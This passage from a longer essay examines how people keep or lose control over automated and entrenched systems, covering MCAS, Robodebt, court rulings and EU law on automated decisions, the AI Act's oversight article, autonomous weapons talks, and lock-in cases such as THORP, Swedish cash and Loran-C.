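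Regulators around the world grounded the MAX. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020 and required pilots to train in a simulator. By then, Boeing had kept MCAS's original job but limited the system in three ways. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the tail further than pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

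### Knowledge, mandate, oversight and return

| Question | Maeslant barrier | TCAS | MCAS before the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone know that it decides well enough? | Only roughly, since storms are rare and the analyses disagree | Fairly well, from many recorded encounters | No, since its safety case assumed faster pilots than Boeing's own test had found |
| Who authorised it? | The government, on the promise of a failure rate that the barrier did not meet | National authorities under international rules, which at first left conflicts with controllers unclear | The FAA, some of whose officials didn't know what it could do |
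| Who checks it and could notice a fault? | Specialists during each closure and periodic assessments, though with a poor risk model | Crews, airlines and accident investigators | Hardly anyone, since pilots didn't know it existed |
| Can people take control back? | Yes, for a single closure, but not easily from the barrier itself | Yes, though a crew that refuses may endanger others, and no country can easily leave alone | Only if pilots recognised the fault and acted in time |

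People could override all three machines, but we can infer little from that about how safe the machines were. At Überlingen, the crew that overrode the machine flew into the other aircraft, while on the Lion Air flight an override might have saved everyone. The specialists at the barrier have the easiest task because a closure takes hours and they can watch each step. Pilots have seconds, so they need to know beforehand, from a rule or training, what to do.

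The three systems also differ in how easily one faulty part can cause a mistake. A single wrong sensor could lead MCAS to bring down an aircraft, and its designers had removed the second condition that might have stopped it. TCAS also depends on the equipment in each aircraft, but the crew can compare its instruction with the view outside and with other warnings. The barrier's builders took failure much more seriously than Boeing did and installed two computers that can take over from each other. They still judged the software more favourably than NRG did, so thorough design did not remove the need for outside scrutiny.

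The authorities could ground the 387 MAX aircraft within days because airlines had other planes to carry passengers, although the grounding was a heavy loss to airlines and Boeing. If Rijkswaterstaat discovered a comparable fault in the barrier's software in November, it couldn't take the barrier out of service while the software was being repaired. It would have to keep using the barrier through the winter, with enough people on site who could close the gates by hand.

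## What inquiries, courts and laws have required

A program that calculates benefits or credit scores decides about one person at a time, unlike a storm barrier, which protects a whole city at once. The person affected can complain, appeal or sue, and such challenges have led courts and lawmakers to set conditions for letting a machine decide. Australia's Robodebt scheme broke nearly all of these conditions, and a public inquiry later worked out how.

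### How Robodebt calculated a debt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare authorities ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover benefits they believed they had overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated its origins and effects. A legal blog post, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), reproduces much of the Commission's overview, which explains how the scheme worked.

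Australian law bases income support on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so someone with no work for two weeks gets help during those weeks. But the tax office had only what employers reported, often a total for a whole year. The Department of Human Services compared these totals with what people had declared and asked them to explain any difference online. If a person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights it covered. It then raised a debt for each fortnight in which this average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit.

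Suppose, with simplified rates, that a student can claim a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above 100 dollars a fortnight. For half the year she works full time, earning 1,300 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and claiming nothing. In the other 13 she studies, earns nothing and claims the full benefit. Her employer reports 16,900 dollars for the year, an average of 650 dollars a fortnight.

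| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | 0 | 650 |
| Benefit due in each of those fortnights | 500 | 225 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | 6,500 | 2,925 |
| Benefit she received | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Debt | 0 | 3,575 |

The student declared everything correctly and owes nothing, but the system would have billed her for 3,575 dollars and could have added a 10 per cent penalty. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that students were especially exposed to such errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

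Averaging could also err in a person's favour. If the student earned 400 dollars in one fortnight on benefit and nothing in the next, she should lose 150 dollars of benefit. Averaging would treat her pay as 200 dollars a fortnight and take away only 100 dollars in total. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), noted that the results went both ways. Undercharging some people does not compensate those who were overcharged.

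### No law and no checks

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed it and agreed that the departments should work on that change. Less than two weeks later, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that didn't mention averaging and claimed no legislation was needed. The cabinet approved the scheme.

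A bill would have had to change the terms of people's benefits years after they had received them, and the Commission thought that parliament and the public would certainly have opposed it. By going ahead without a bill, officials avoided the one step at which elected representatives could have refused.

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but had treated differences only as a reason to look more closely. Each year officers investigated the most serious-looking 20,000 or so of about 300,000 differences. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer supply exact pay records. For 2016–17 the department planned 783,000 reviews, nearly 40 times as many, and to afford them it removed the officers from most cases.

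Recipients then had to prove that they owed nothing. Reviews went back up to five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Many letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that averaging would become the usual method. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had reviewed.

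Robodebt acted unless someone objected, and objecting required evidence that many people no longer had. The software had errors, such as counting one job twice when an employer's name was written two different ways, but most of the harm came from the parts that worked as intended.

### Why nobody stopped it

From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. By Christmas, newspapers reported demonstrably wrong debts, families who could not pay, and people who first heard of a debt from a debt collector. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the Commission's finding that a number of people died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. Some of these deaths may have led to individual case reviews, but none led the departments to review the scheme.

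A whistleblower in the benefits service reported in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people had already supplied. From that year, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish those rulings, and the department did not appeal them or change its method.

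Glenn, as Ombudsman, was in the best position to intervene. The Department of Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from him, then gave it to him with the false explanation that officials had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. He concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, but warned that incomplete information could distort them. The system did divide the totals correctly, but the serious question was whether the law allowed it to divide them at all. To answer that question, he depended on officials who were misleading him.

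In November 2019 the government consented to court orders in a case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the recipients. SBS correctly describes this as the Federal Court finding averaging unlawful, but the government's consent meant that no judge had to decide the question after a contested trial. The government then stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. It repaid 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly 2,000 dollars each, and wrote off debts of 1.751 billion dollars. It had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years. It settled a class action in 2020 and agreed in 2025 to pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation.

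The department could pay benefits without the scheme, so nothing technical prevented the government from ending it earlier. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it in early 2017. Instead, ministers attacked the scheme's critics in the media and maintained that the system had not changed.

The Commission recommended that when government services automate decisions, the people affected should have a clear way to seek review, and departments should explain the process in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. Publishing the formula would probably have ended Robodebt quickly, because anyone who had worked for half a year could see what was wrong with it. The Commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but did not recommend giving it the power to suspend a system. Robodebt's critics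 had plenty of evidence but could not suspend it, so an auditor who could only report might have done little better. The government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle.

### Algorithms that revise their own rules

France's Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) can review a law before it takes effect. Its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) concerned a data protection law that let algorithms alone make administrative decisions about people in more cases. Senators challenged the law, arguing among other things that an administration using self-learning algorithms would no longer be applying rules set in advance.

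The Council upheld the law because it limits how the administration can use algorithms to make decisions. The administration must tell the person affected that an algorithm made the decision and, if she asks, explain how it mainly works. If it can't explain this without revealing a protected secret, it may not let the algorithm decide alone. She can appeal to the administration, which must then reconsider the decision without relying only on the algorithm, and afterwards she can appeal to a court. The algorithm may not use sensitive data such as health or religion. It must apply rules and criteria that the administration has defined beforehand, and only rules that are already law, so the Council did not think officials were giving up their power to make rules.

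The Council also required the administration to understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form she can follow, how it handled her case. It therefore concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules can't be the sole basis of such a decision unless the responsible authority controls and validates the revisions.

Under this ruling, if software made monthly changes to the rate at which claimants lose benefit, an official would have to approve each change before the software used it to decide claims alone. This would stop the rate from drifting unnoticed, provided the official compared each new rate with the original as well as with the previous month's.

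The ban on unsupervised revision wouldn't cover a program that learned its criteria from past decisions and then stopped learning, because it doesn't revise anything while in use. The duty to explain might cover it, since officials who can't say why the program refused a claim can't give the claimant a detailed explanation.

The Conseil constitutionnel kept to this approach in its 2023 decision on the law for the Paris Olympics. The law allowed software to scan video footage for signs of danger, and in upholding it the Council relied on people remaining in control of the software and of any changes to it. The file the Council compiled for the decision lists the 2018 ruling among its precedents on algorithms.

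### A fraud detector that the court could not inspect

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation authorising SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud detection system, violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI (a Dutch abbreviation for "system risk indication") let public bodies pool records on matters such as work, tax, housing and debts, and a risk model then flagged people for possible fraud investigation. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation had brought the case.

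The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but objected that nobody outside the government could verify how SyRI worked. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It assured the court that the model did not learn by itself, but the court could not check this. The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so they could hardly contest it. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that it would discriminate against poorer people and immigrants without anyone noticing.

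The state's worry about evasion was reasonable, since many people would file returns just below a tax office's exact thresholds if it published them. That could justify keeping the model from the public, but not from the judges. The court could not determine whether SyRI was accurate, and it held the state responsible for leaving everyone unable to check.

### Scores that in effect decide

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a more general protection. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly serious way. There are three exceptions:

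- the decision is necessary for a contract with her,
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or
- she has explicitly consented.

If the exception is a contract or consent, she can still give her view, contest the decision and insist that a human step in. Decisions that use sensitive data face tighter limits.

Article 22 would probably have prohibited Robodebt, which made decisions automatically and without legal authority. Its weakness is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can have a person give final approval and then argue that it doesn't apply.

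The EU's Court of Justice addressed this argument on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

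The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. According to the referring German court, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also reasoned that the woman could otherwise get an explanation from nobody, because the bank had never seen the calculation and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision it had not made.

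In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had the formal authority and the score had the real authority. The court attached the legal duties to the real authority, which makes them harder to avoid by having a person sign off. The Amsterdam appeal court had taken a similar view in April 2023, describing Uber's human review of decisions to block some drivers as not much more than symbolic.

It is less clear how a court should tell when someone "draws strongly" on a score. A bank's records would help. If loan officers approve 150 of every 1,000 applicants with poor scores, they must be considering something else, but if they approve only three, the score looks decisive. However, if a score is very accurate, officers who investigated each case independently would also nearly always agree with it. A court would also have to ask what other information the officers had and whether they had time to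 use it.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice returned to the secrecy problem in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Dutch government could have used a similar arrangement to let judges examine SyRI.

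### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that help decide on public benefits, loans, jobs, policing and asylum, and those that serve as safety components in products such as lifts. Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems.

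Its first paragraph requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the second, oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The third requires the amount of oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it, called the deployer, or do both.

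The fourth paragraph lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies them to an official who oversees a program that assesses housing claims.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the official |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | She knows that it does badly on irregular incomes and can see a sudden rise in refusals |
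| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | She has learned how readily people accept a refusal that a program proposes |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "82" is a probability or a rank |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can grant a claim that it refused |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can halt it without cutting off payments already due |

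The fifth paragraph applies to systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration and border control where they consider it disproportionate. Separate verification is important, given that having a partner at the same task helped Skitka's students so little.

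Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This addresses cases like Robodebt, where officers could see a mistake but were not allowed to correct it.

Clause (b) is the weakest of the five, because warnings about over-reliance reduced only some kinds of error in the experiments, and a provider can't make anyone remain aware. The Act also doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. A hurried official might have all five abilities and still approve nearly everything. Technical standards and the courts will determine whether that counts as "effective" oversight. A regulator could make effectiveness measurable by having providers plant errors among the cases and report how many the overseers found.

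The Act's definition of AI leaves another gap. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. A machine-learning program that reclaimed benefits would be high-risk, but Robodebt's averaging was a simple rule and would probably fall outside the Act. A government could therefore face fewer duties for using a crude method than for using a more accurate one.

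None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for uses such as benefits and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

### The German rules on systems nobody can escape

Article 14 protects people from a machine that someone is using, but it doesn't help a person who would prefer that nobody used the machine on her at all. In June 2017, the German transport ministry's ethics commission on automated and connected driving, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, addressed that problem in a set of 20 rules.

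The commission held that the authorities should license automated driving only if it promises to do less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. Under Rule 6, introducing such technology may even be "socially and ethically mandated" if it can prevent harm. But in the same rule the commission called a legal duty to use fully automated transport, or "the causation of practical inescapability", ethically questionable if it means submitting to technological imperatives. It added that nobody may degrade a person to a mere element in a network.

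The rule is weaker than a ban, because the German word for "questionable", *bedenklich*, expresses only serious doubt, and the doubt applies only if the condition about technological imperatives is met. The rule is still unusual because it covers compulsion that no law imposes. Suppose insurers charge so much for human driving that only the rich can afford it, driving schools close, and a village loses its last bus with a driver. Its residents have no legal duty to use a driverless car, but in practice they can't get to a hospital without one. The commission did not say at what point in such a development driverless cars become inescapable, or who should prevent this when no single company or ministry has caused it.

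Other rules from the commission say that it must always be clear whether the human or the system is responsible, and that engineers should design cars so that an abrupt emergency handover to the driver is practically never necessary. The commission accepted cars that go on learning while in use only if this makes them safer and doesn't undermine the other rules. Its rules were advisory. In 2021 Germany passed a law that allows driverless vehicles in approved areas and requires a human supervisor who can switch a vehicle off remotely. Passengers have no such power.

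### The talks on autonomous weapons

Robodebt's victims could get their money back, but deaths caused by autonomous weapons can't be reversed, and states have struggled to agree on rules for these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes them as weapons that select and attack targets based on what their sensors detect, without a human choosing each target. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

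The parties hold a review conference every five years, and the latest took place in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. An expert group had already drawn up "elements for an instrument" that could serve as a basis for negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

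The conference agreed that the expert group should "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners saw another delay, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talking. Both descriptions are fair, because the group now has to produce a text, which is new, but the states that opposed a treaty can still block it in 2028.

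The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Three days after the conference, the ICRC's president, Spoljaric (2026, *ICRC president*), told the UN Security Council that warfare must stay within the limits of human control.

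Opponents of autonomous weapons make two different arguments. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, doubts that a weapon can tell a soldier who is fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender, whom the Geneva Conventions protect. Better sensors and software could in principle resolve that doubt, so a treaty based only on Haines's argument might lose its justification as the technology improved. Guterres calls letting machines decide to kill a moral red line, an objection that greater accuracy would not answer. A treaty based on his argument would have to explain why states should keep a human in charge even if the human killed more people by mistake.

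Delay matters because armies may come to depend on such weapons. An army that faces autonomous drones will be reluctant to give up its own, since human operators may be too slow to respond. Each army that adopts them gives its rivals the same reason to keep theirs. Reports differ on whether such weapons are already in use. WGCU describes the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control, while AP cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few cases.

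Supporters of a treaty could also leave the consensus process, as countries did when they negotiated the landmine ban in Ottawa in the 1990s. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto, backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Such a treaty would not bind states that stayed out. The United States never ratified the landmine ban, though WGCU reports that it eventually stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stocks. The same restraint seems unlikely with a weapon that the leading armies regard as decisive.

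### What the law settles and what it leaves open

Courts and lawmakers have been firmest about who may authorise the use of a machine. A public authority needs a legal basis, and the machine must apply the law as it stands. Even a law passed by parliament is not enough if it leaves the affected people unable to find out what the machine did to them. The rules are weaker in the private sector, where a customer's consent can be enough under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if she is applying for a loan she badly needs. They are weakest between states, because no parliament can authorise a weapon on behalf of the people it will be used against.

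The law is much less specific about how well a machine must decide. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy without setting a figure, and the judges in the French, Dutch and SCHUFA cases did not compare the machines with human officials. The German commission's requirement of a positive balance of risks comes closest to a test, and it works for driving because crashes can be counted. It would be harder to apply to benefits, where someone would first have to establish which decisions were right.

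People now have rights to an explanation of a machine's decision, to an appeal and to a human who can overrule it. Most of these rights depend on the affected person noticing a problem and having the energy to pursue it. Fewer than half of the people in the Robodebt pilots made contact. The AI Act puts more of the burden on organisations, but it mainly requires that someone be able to catch an error, which doesn't show that anyone does.

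The legal requirements for taking back control are the least developed. Article 14 of the AI Act covers stopping a system and overriding a single output, and regulators can order a company to withdraw a non-compliant system from the market. But neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires an agency to keep staff who could decide claims without the program, or to estimate what returning to human decisions would cost.

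EU lawmakers have imposed something like this on banks and other financial firms. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, these firms must have an exit plan for any outside computer service that supports a critical function, so that they can leave the supplier without disrupting their business. The plan may be to move to another supplier, so a bank could comply without employing anyone able to assess a loan by hand. The Act covers only the financial sector, so it doesn't require a welfare ministry to have an exit plan.

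## How societies became dependent on a technology, and how some went back

Britain took forty years to get out of a nuclear project that had lost its purpose before it opened. Sweden has passed a law to stop cash from disappearing, and several governments that shut down their ground-based navigation systems have considered rebuilding them. These technologies don't make decisions the way a benefits program does, but people could come to rely on machines that do, or get stuck with them, in similar ways.

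Kaeser (2004) argues in *Autonome Artefakte* that the pattern of behaviour a device has created continues after the device is switched off. Kaeser therefore calls it misleading to dismiss worries about dependence, as people often do, by pointing out that anyone can switch a device off.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because a technology's effects become clear only as people put it into products, use it widely and build social and economic life around it.

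In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling observe that scholars often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument. He wanted people to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply, rather than rely on better predictions. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost.

Suppose a town expects to need more electricity. It can build one large power station for 1,000 million pounds, or ten small ones for 120 million each, one a year. If demand grows as expected, the large station saves 200 million. If demand stops growing after three years, the town can stop building small stations after spending 360 million. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of this is more than about 24 per cent.

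Collingridge thought that long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure make a technology hard to correct. He also described how a mistaken forecast can seem to come true, which he called the hedging circle. If planners fear an energy shortage more than a surplus, they build generously. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, so demand grows as the planners predicted.

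Critics have objected that Collingridge treats technology and society as separate things, one of which must control the other. Genus and Stirling add that he wanted affected people to have a say but didn't explain how to identify them or give them real influence. His dilemma also assumes that people learn of a technology's harms late, but critics of Britain's reprocessing plant predicted many of its problems before construction began.

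### How Britain got stuck with THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in north-west England, dissolved spent fuel from nuclear power stations and separated out the plutonium. British planners wanted the plutonium for fast breeder reactors, which would use nuclear fuel far more efficiently than ordinary reactors. *Endless Trouble* (Forwood, MacKerron and Walker, 2019) recounts the plant's history. In a 1999 book about the plant, Walker used the term "entrapment" for a commitment that its makers can't get out of.

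In 1977 the judge Roger Parker held a public inquiry into whether Britain should build a plant to reprocess fuel from its newer nuclear reactors. The campaign group Friends of the Earth argued that reprocessing was unnecessary because the fuel's metal casing would not corrode in storage ponds. Parker concluded that Britain would need reprocessing "at some time" and should therefore build the plant without delay. He took seriously a scenario in which Britain would have eight fast breeder reactors by 2001, although it had only a prototype at the time of the inquiry.

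The House of Commons backed the plant in May 1978 by 224 votes to 80. David Steel, the Liberal leader, warned that Parliament would find it hard to draw back later. The Conservative Michael Heseltine replied that the irreversible decision would come only when construction began, in four or five years. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, promised that members could review progress at many stages. But Parliament hardly looked at the project again for 15 years, while British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), the state-owned company behind it, took on one commitment after another.

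| Date | What happened | What stopping would then have involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–81 | BNFL agreed to reprocess 4,545 tons of fuel from seven foreign countries | Breaking contracts that governments had endorsed |
| 1984–92 | BNFL built the plant for £2.8 billion, mostly with foreign customers' money | Perhaps repaying the customers |
| 1994 | Staff cut up the first spent fuel | Dismantling a radioactive plant |
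| 1994–97 | BNFL built a second plant to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel | Leaving the second plant short of material |

The case for THORP had collapsed by the time construction began. Nuclear power had become more expensive, energy was plentiful, and governments were scaling back their fast breeder programmes. In 1990 Britain announced that it would close its own.

The best chance to stop came in 1992 and 1993, when the plant was complete but still free of radioactive material. Tom Burke, an adviser to the environment secretary and a former director of Friends of the Earth, got a plan to scrap the plant onto senior officials' agenda. Under the plan, BNFL would store the customers' fuel for a fee, and any customer who needed plutonium could have some from Britain's existing stock. Scrapping the plant then would have avoided the cost of dismantling it once it was contaminated.

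The officials feared that customers would demand their money back and that Japan, a major investor in British industry, would see Britain as unreliable. The £2.8 billion was gone either way, but repaying the customers would have been a real cost of stopping. Walker reports that the Japanese and German utilities longed to get out themselves. But German law still required the German utilities to have their fuel reprocessed, and the Japanese utilities needed somewhere to send theirs. Germany dropped its requirement in May 1994, two months after THORP started work. Because the officials never took Burke's plan seriously, nobody found out whether the customers would have settled.

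One official later wrote to Walker that the effort to make the decision "legally bullet-proof" had crowded out any debate about its merits. BNFL and the government also put heavy pressure on Scottish Nuclear, an electricity company that expected to save £45 million a year by storing its fuel instead. The company gave up its plan, which might have been an example for others.

THORP reprocessed 9,331 tons in about 25 years, less than a third of what its design allowed. In 2005 workers discovered that 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel had leaked from a broken pipe, probably over nine months. Staff had ignored warnings from instruments because they believed a new plant could not leak.

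THORP closed in November 2018, after BNFL had ceased to exist. A public body responsible for cleaning up nuclear sites had taken over in 2005, but it also needed income and chose to finish the contracts before closing. Keeping THORP open longer would have required billions of pounds in upgrades. The latest estimate for decommissioning it is £3.7 billion. The second plant cost £1.4 billion and made 13.8 tons of fuel in its lifetime, though it was designed to make 120 tons a year. Britain still has no settled plan for about 30 tons of plutonium from THORP.

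Forwood had campaigned against THORP, and Walker thinks the government should have listened to the plant's critics. THORP probably lost money overall, though nobody has published full accounts. It brought well-paid jobs to a poor area, which helps explain its political support. But Britain was never dependent on THORP, since other countries stored their spent fuel safely and more cheaply. Britain was still locked in, because every party able to stop the plant preferred to put off the consequences of doing so.

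### How Sweden kept cash usable

Sweden largely stopped using cash in shops without anyone deciding to abolish it. The *Payments Report 2026* (2026) from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, gives survey results on how people pay. Fifteen years before the report, 40 per cent of people had paid cash for their most recent purchase in a shop. The share had fallen to 10 per cent by 2023 and 5 per cent by 2025.

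Each cash sale costs a shop more to handle as fewer customers pay in cash. Suppose a shop makes 5,000 sales a month and spends a fixed 2,000 kronor a month on handling cash. If 40 per cent of customers pay in cash, the cost is 1 krona per cash sale. If 5 per cent do, it is 8 kronor. Some shops then stop accepting cash, which gives people less reason to carry it. As in Arthur's model of lock-in, even people who would rather keep the older method eventually switch. About one in three Swedes who wanted to pay cash in a shop have had it refused.

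Almost half of respondents in the 2025 survey thought the decline in cash use was bad, compared with 36 per cent in 2022. The Riksbank suggests that Russia's invasion of Ukraine made people think more about crises. People can pay by card every day and still, without contradiction, want cash to be available if cards fail. But if everyone relies on others to keep cash in circulation, it may not be available when they need it.

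A failure in 2025 showed how fragile Sweden's cash system had become. For several years a single company, Loomis, had transported nearly all of the country's cash. That summer Bankomat, which runs cash machines for the banks, started moving its own cash, and between May and September up to 30 per cent of its machines were out of service at times. By law, at most 0.3 per cent of the population may live more than 25 kilometres from a place to withdraw cash. The banks still met this requirement, partly by counting ICA supermarkets, which made up about 41 per cent of withdrawal points in December 2025. Only customers of two banks can withdraw money there, and only when the till holds enough. The supervisors' statistics therefore looked acceptable while many people could not easily get cash.

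The Swedish government responded with a bill, *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026), arguing that cash had to remain usable for the most basic goods. Parliament passed it, with effect from 1 July 2026 (Riksdag, *The possibility to use cash to be improved*). Food shops and pharmacies must accept cash at staffed checkouts, with some exceptions, and banks must provide enough places to deposit it. Parliament also asked the government to investigate whether the duty to accept cash should cover some public services.

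The Social Democrats supported the bill but argued in a Riksdag motion that it would mainly set a norm, because 97 per cent of food shops already accepted cash. That is a weakness if the aim is to make people use cash again, but it also meant that the law would cost shops little. If parliament had waited until half of the food shops had gone cashless, it would have had to force thousands of them to buy tills and arrange cash deliveries.

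The Riksbank has also opened two new cash depots. It advises households to keep about 1,000 kronor in cash per adult, enough for a week's essentials, and encourages people to spend cash from time to time to keep the system running. Such spending resembles a pilot's scheduled practice, except that the Riksbank has to persuade millions of people who each gain little from it. It can't yet claim success, since the share of purchases made in cash has only fallen.

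### Satellite navigation and the backups it replaced

A GPS receiver calculates its position from timing signals sent by satellites about 20,000 kilometres up. The signals are so faint when they arrive that a small transmitter on the ground can drown them out or imitate them. Loran-C, an older system for ships and aircraft, used powerful low-frequency transmitters on land, whose signals are much harder to jam. It was less accurate than GPS, and most of its users moved to GPS.

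The US Coast Guard switched off its Loran-C transmitters in February 2010, which the government expected to save about 190 million dollars over five years, or 38 million a year. A panel led by Bradford Parkinson, the chief architect of GPS, had unanimously recommended upgrading the system and keeping it as a backup. RTI International, a research institute, later estimated that losing GPS would cost the United States about a billion dollars a day. A backup that prevented half of that loss would be worth 38 million dollars a year if GPS failed for a day more than about once every 13 years. This leaves out the cost of the upgrade, and GPS has never failed nationwide for a whole day, so the government's choice was risky but not obviously foolish.

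Going back has been slow. Crews demolished some of the towers, including one in Alaska taller than the Eiffel Tower, until Congress halted the work in 2014. In 2018 Congress told the transportation department to set up a ground-based backup for GPS time signals within two years if there was money for it, but the deadline passed without a backup in place.

Britain wanted to keep an upgraded version of Loran, but a receiver needs signals from at least three transmitters to work out its position, and the others were abroad. After France and Norway switched theirs off at the end of 2015, the British transmitter could provide only the time. In 2023 the British government announced that it would develop a proposal for a national system.

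US aviation authorities are keeping some of their ground beacons as a backup to GPS. They have been cutting the network from about 900 beacons to about 590, enough for a pilot who loses GPS anywhere over the mainland to reach a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. This costs more each year than closing the network, but the authorities won't have to rebuild it in an emergency.

The US Naval Academy stopped requiring officers to learn to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed the lessons in 2015, partly because of fears of cyberattacks. Experienced teachers were still available because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, which its students needed for their licences. The course takes only a few hours, and under a clear sky a good navigator can fix a ship's position to within a mile or two. That is enough in the middle of an ocean, but it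 doesn't help a ship enter a harbour in fog. A sextant also can't supply the precise time that telephone networks take from GPS.

### Signs that a point of no return is near

These cases suggest four signs to look for: the old equipment is gone, the skills are gone, people have built other systems around the new technology, and those it harms can't order a change.

| Sign | THORP | Swedish cash | Satellite navigation |
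|---|---|---|---|
| The old equipment is gone | No, storage remained possible | Partly, with fewer cash machines and depots | Yes for much of Loran, no for aviation beacons |
| The skills are gone | No | Hardly | Partly, but some teachers remained |
| Other systems depend on it | Yes, including contracts and a second plant | Yes, since many shops and services assume digital payment | Yes, including telephone networks |
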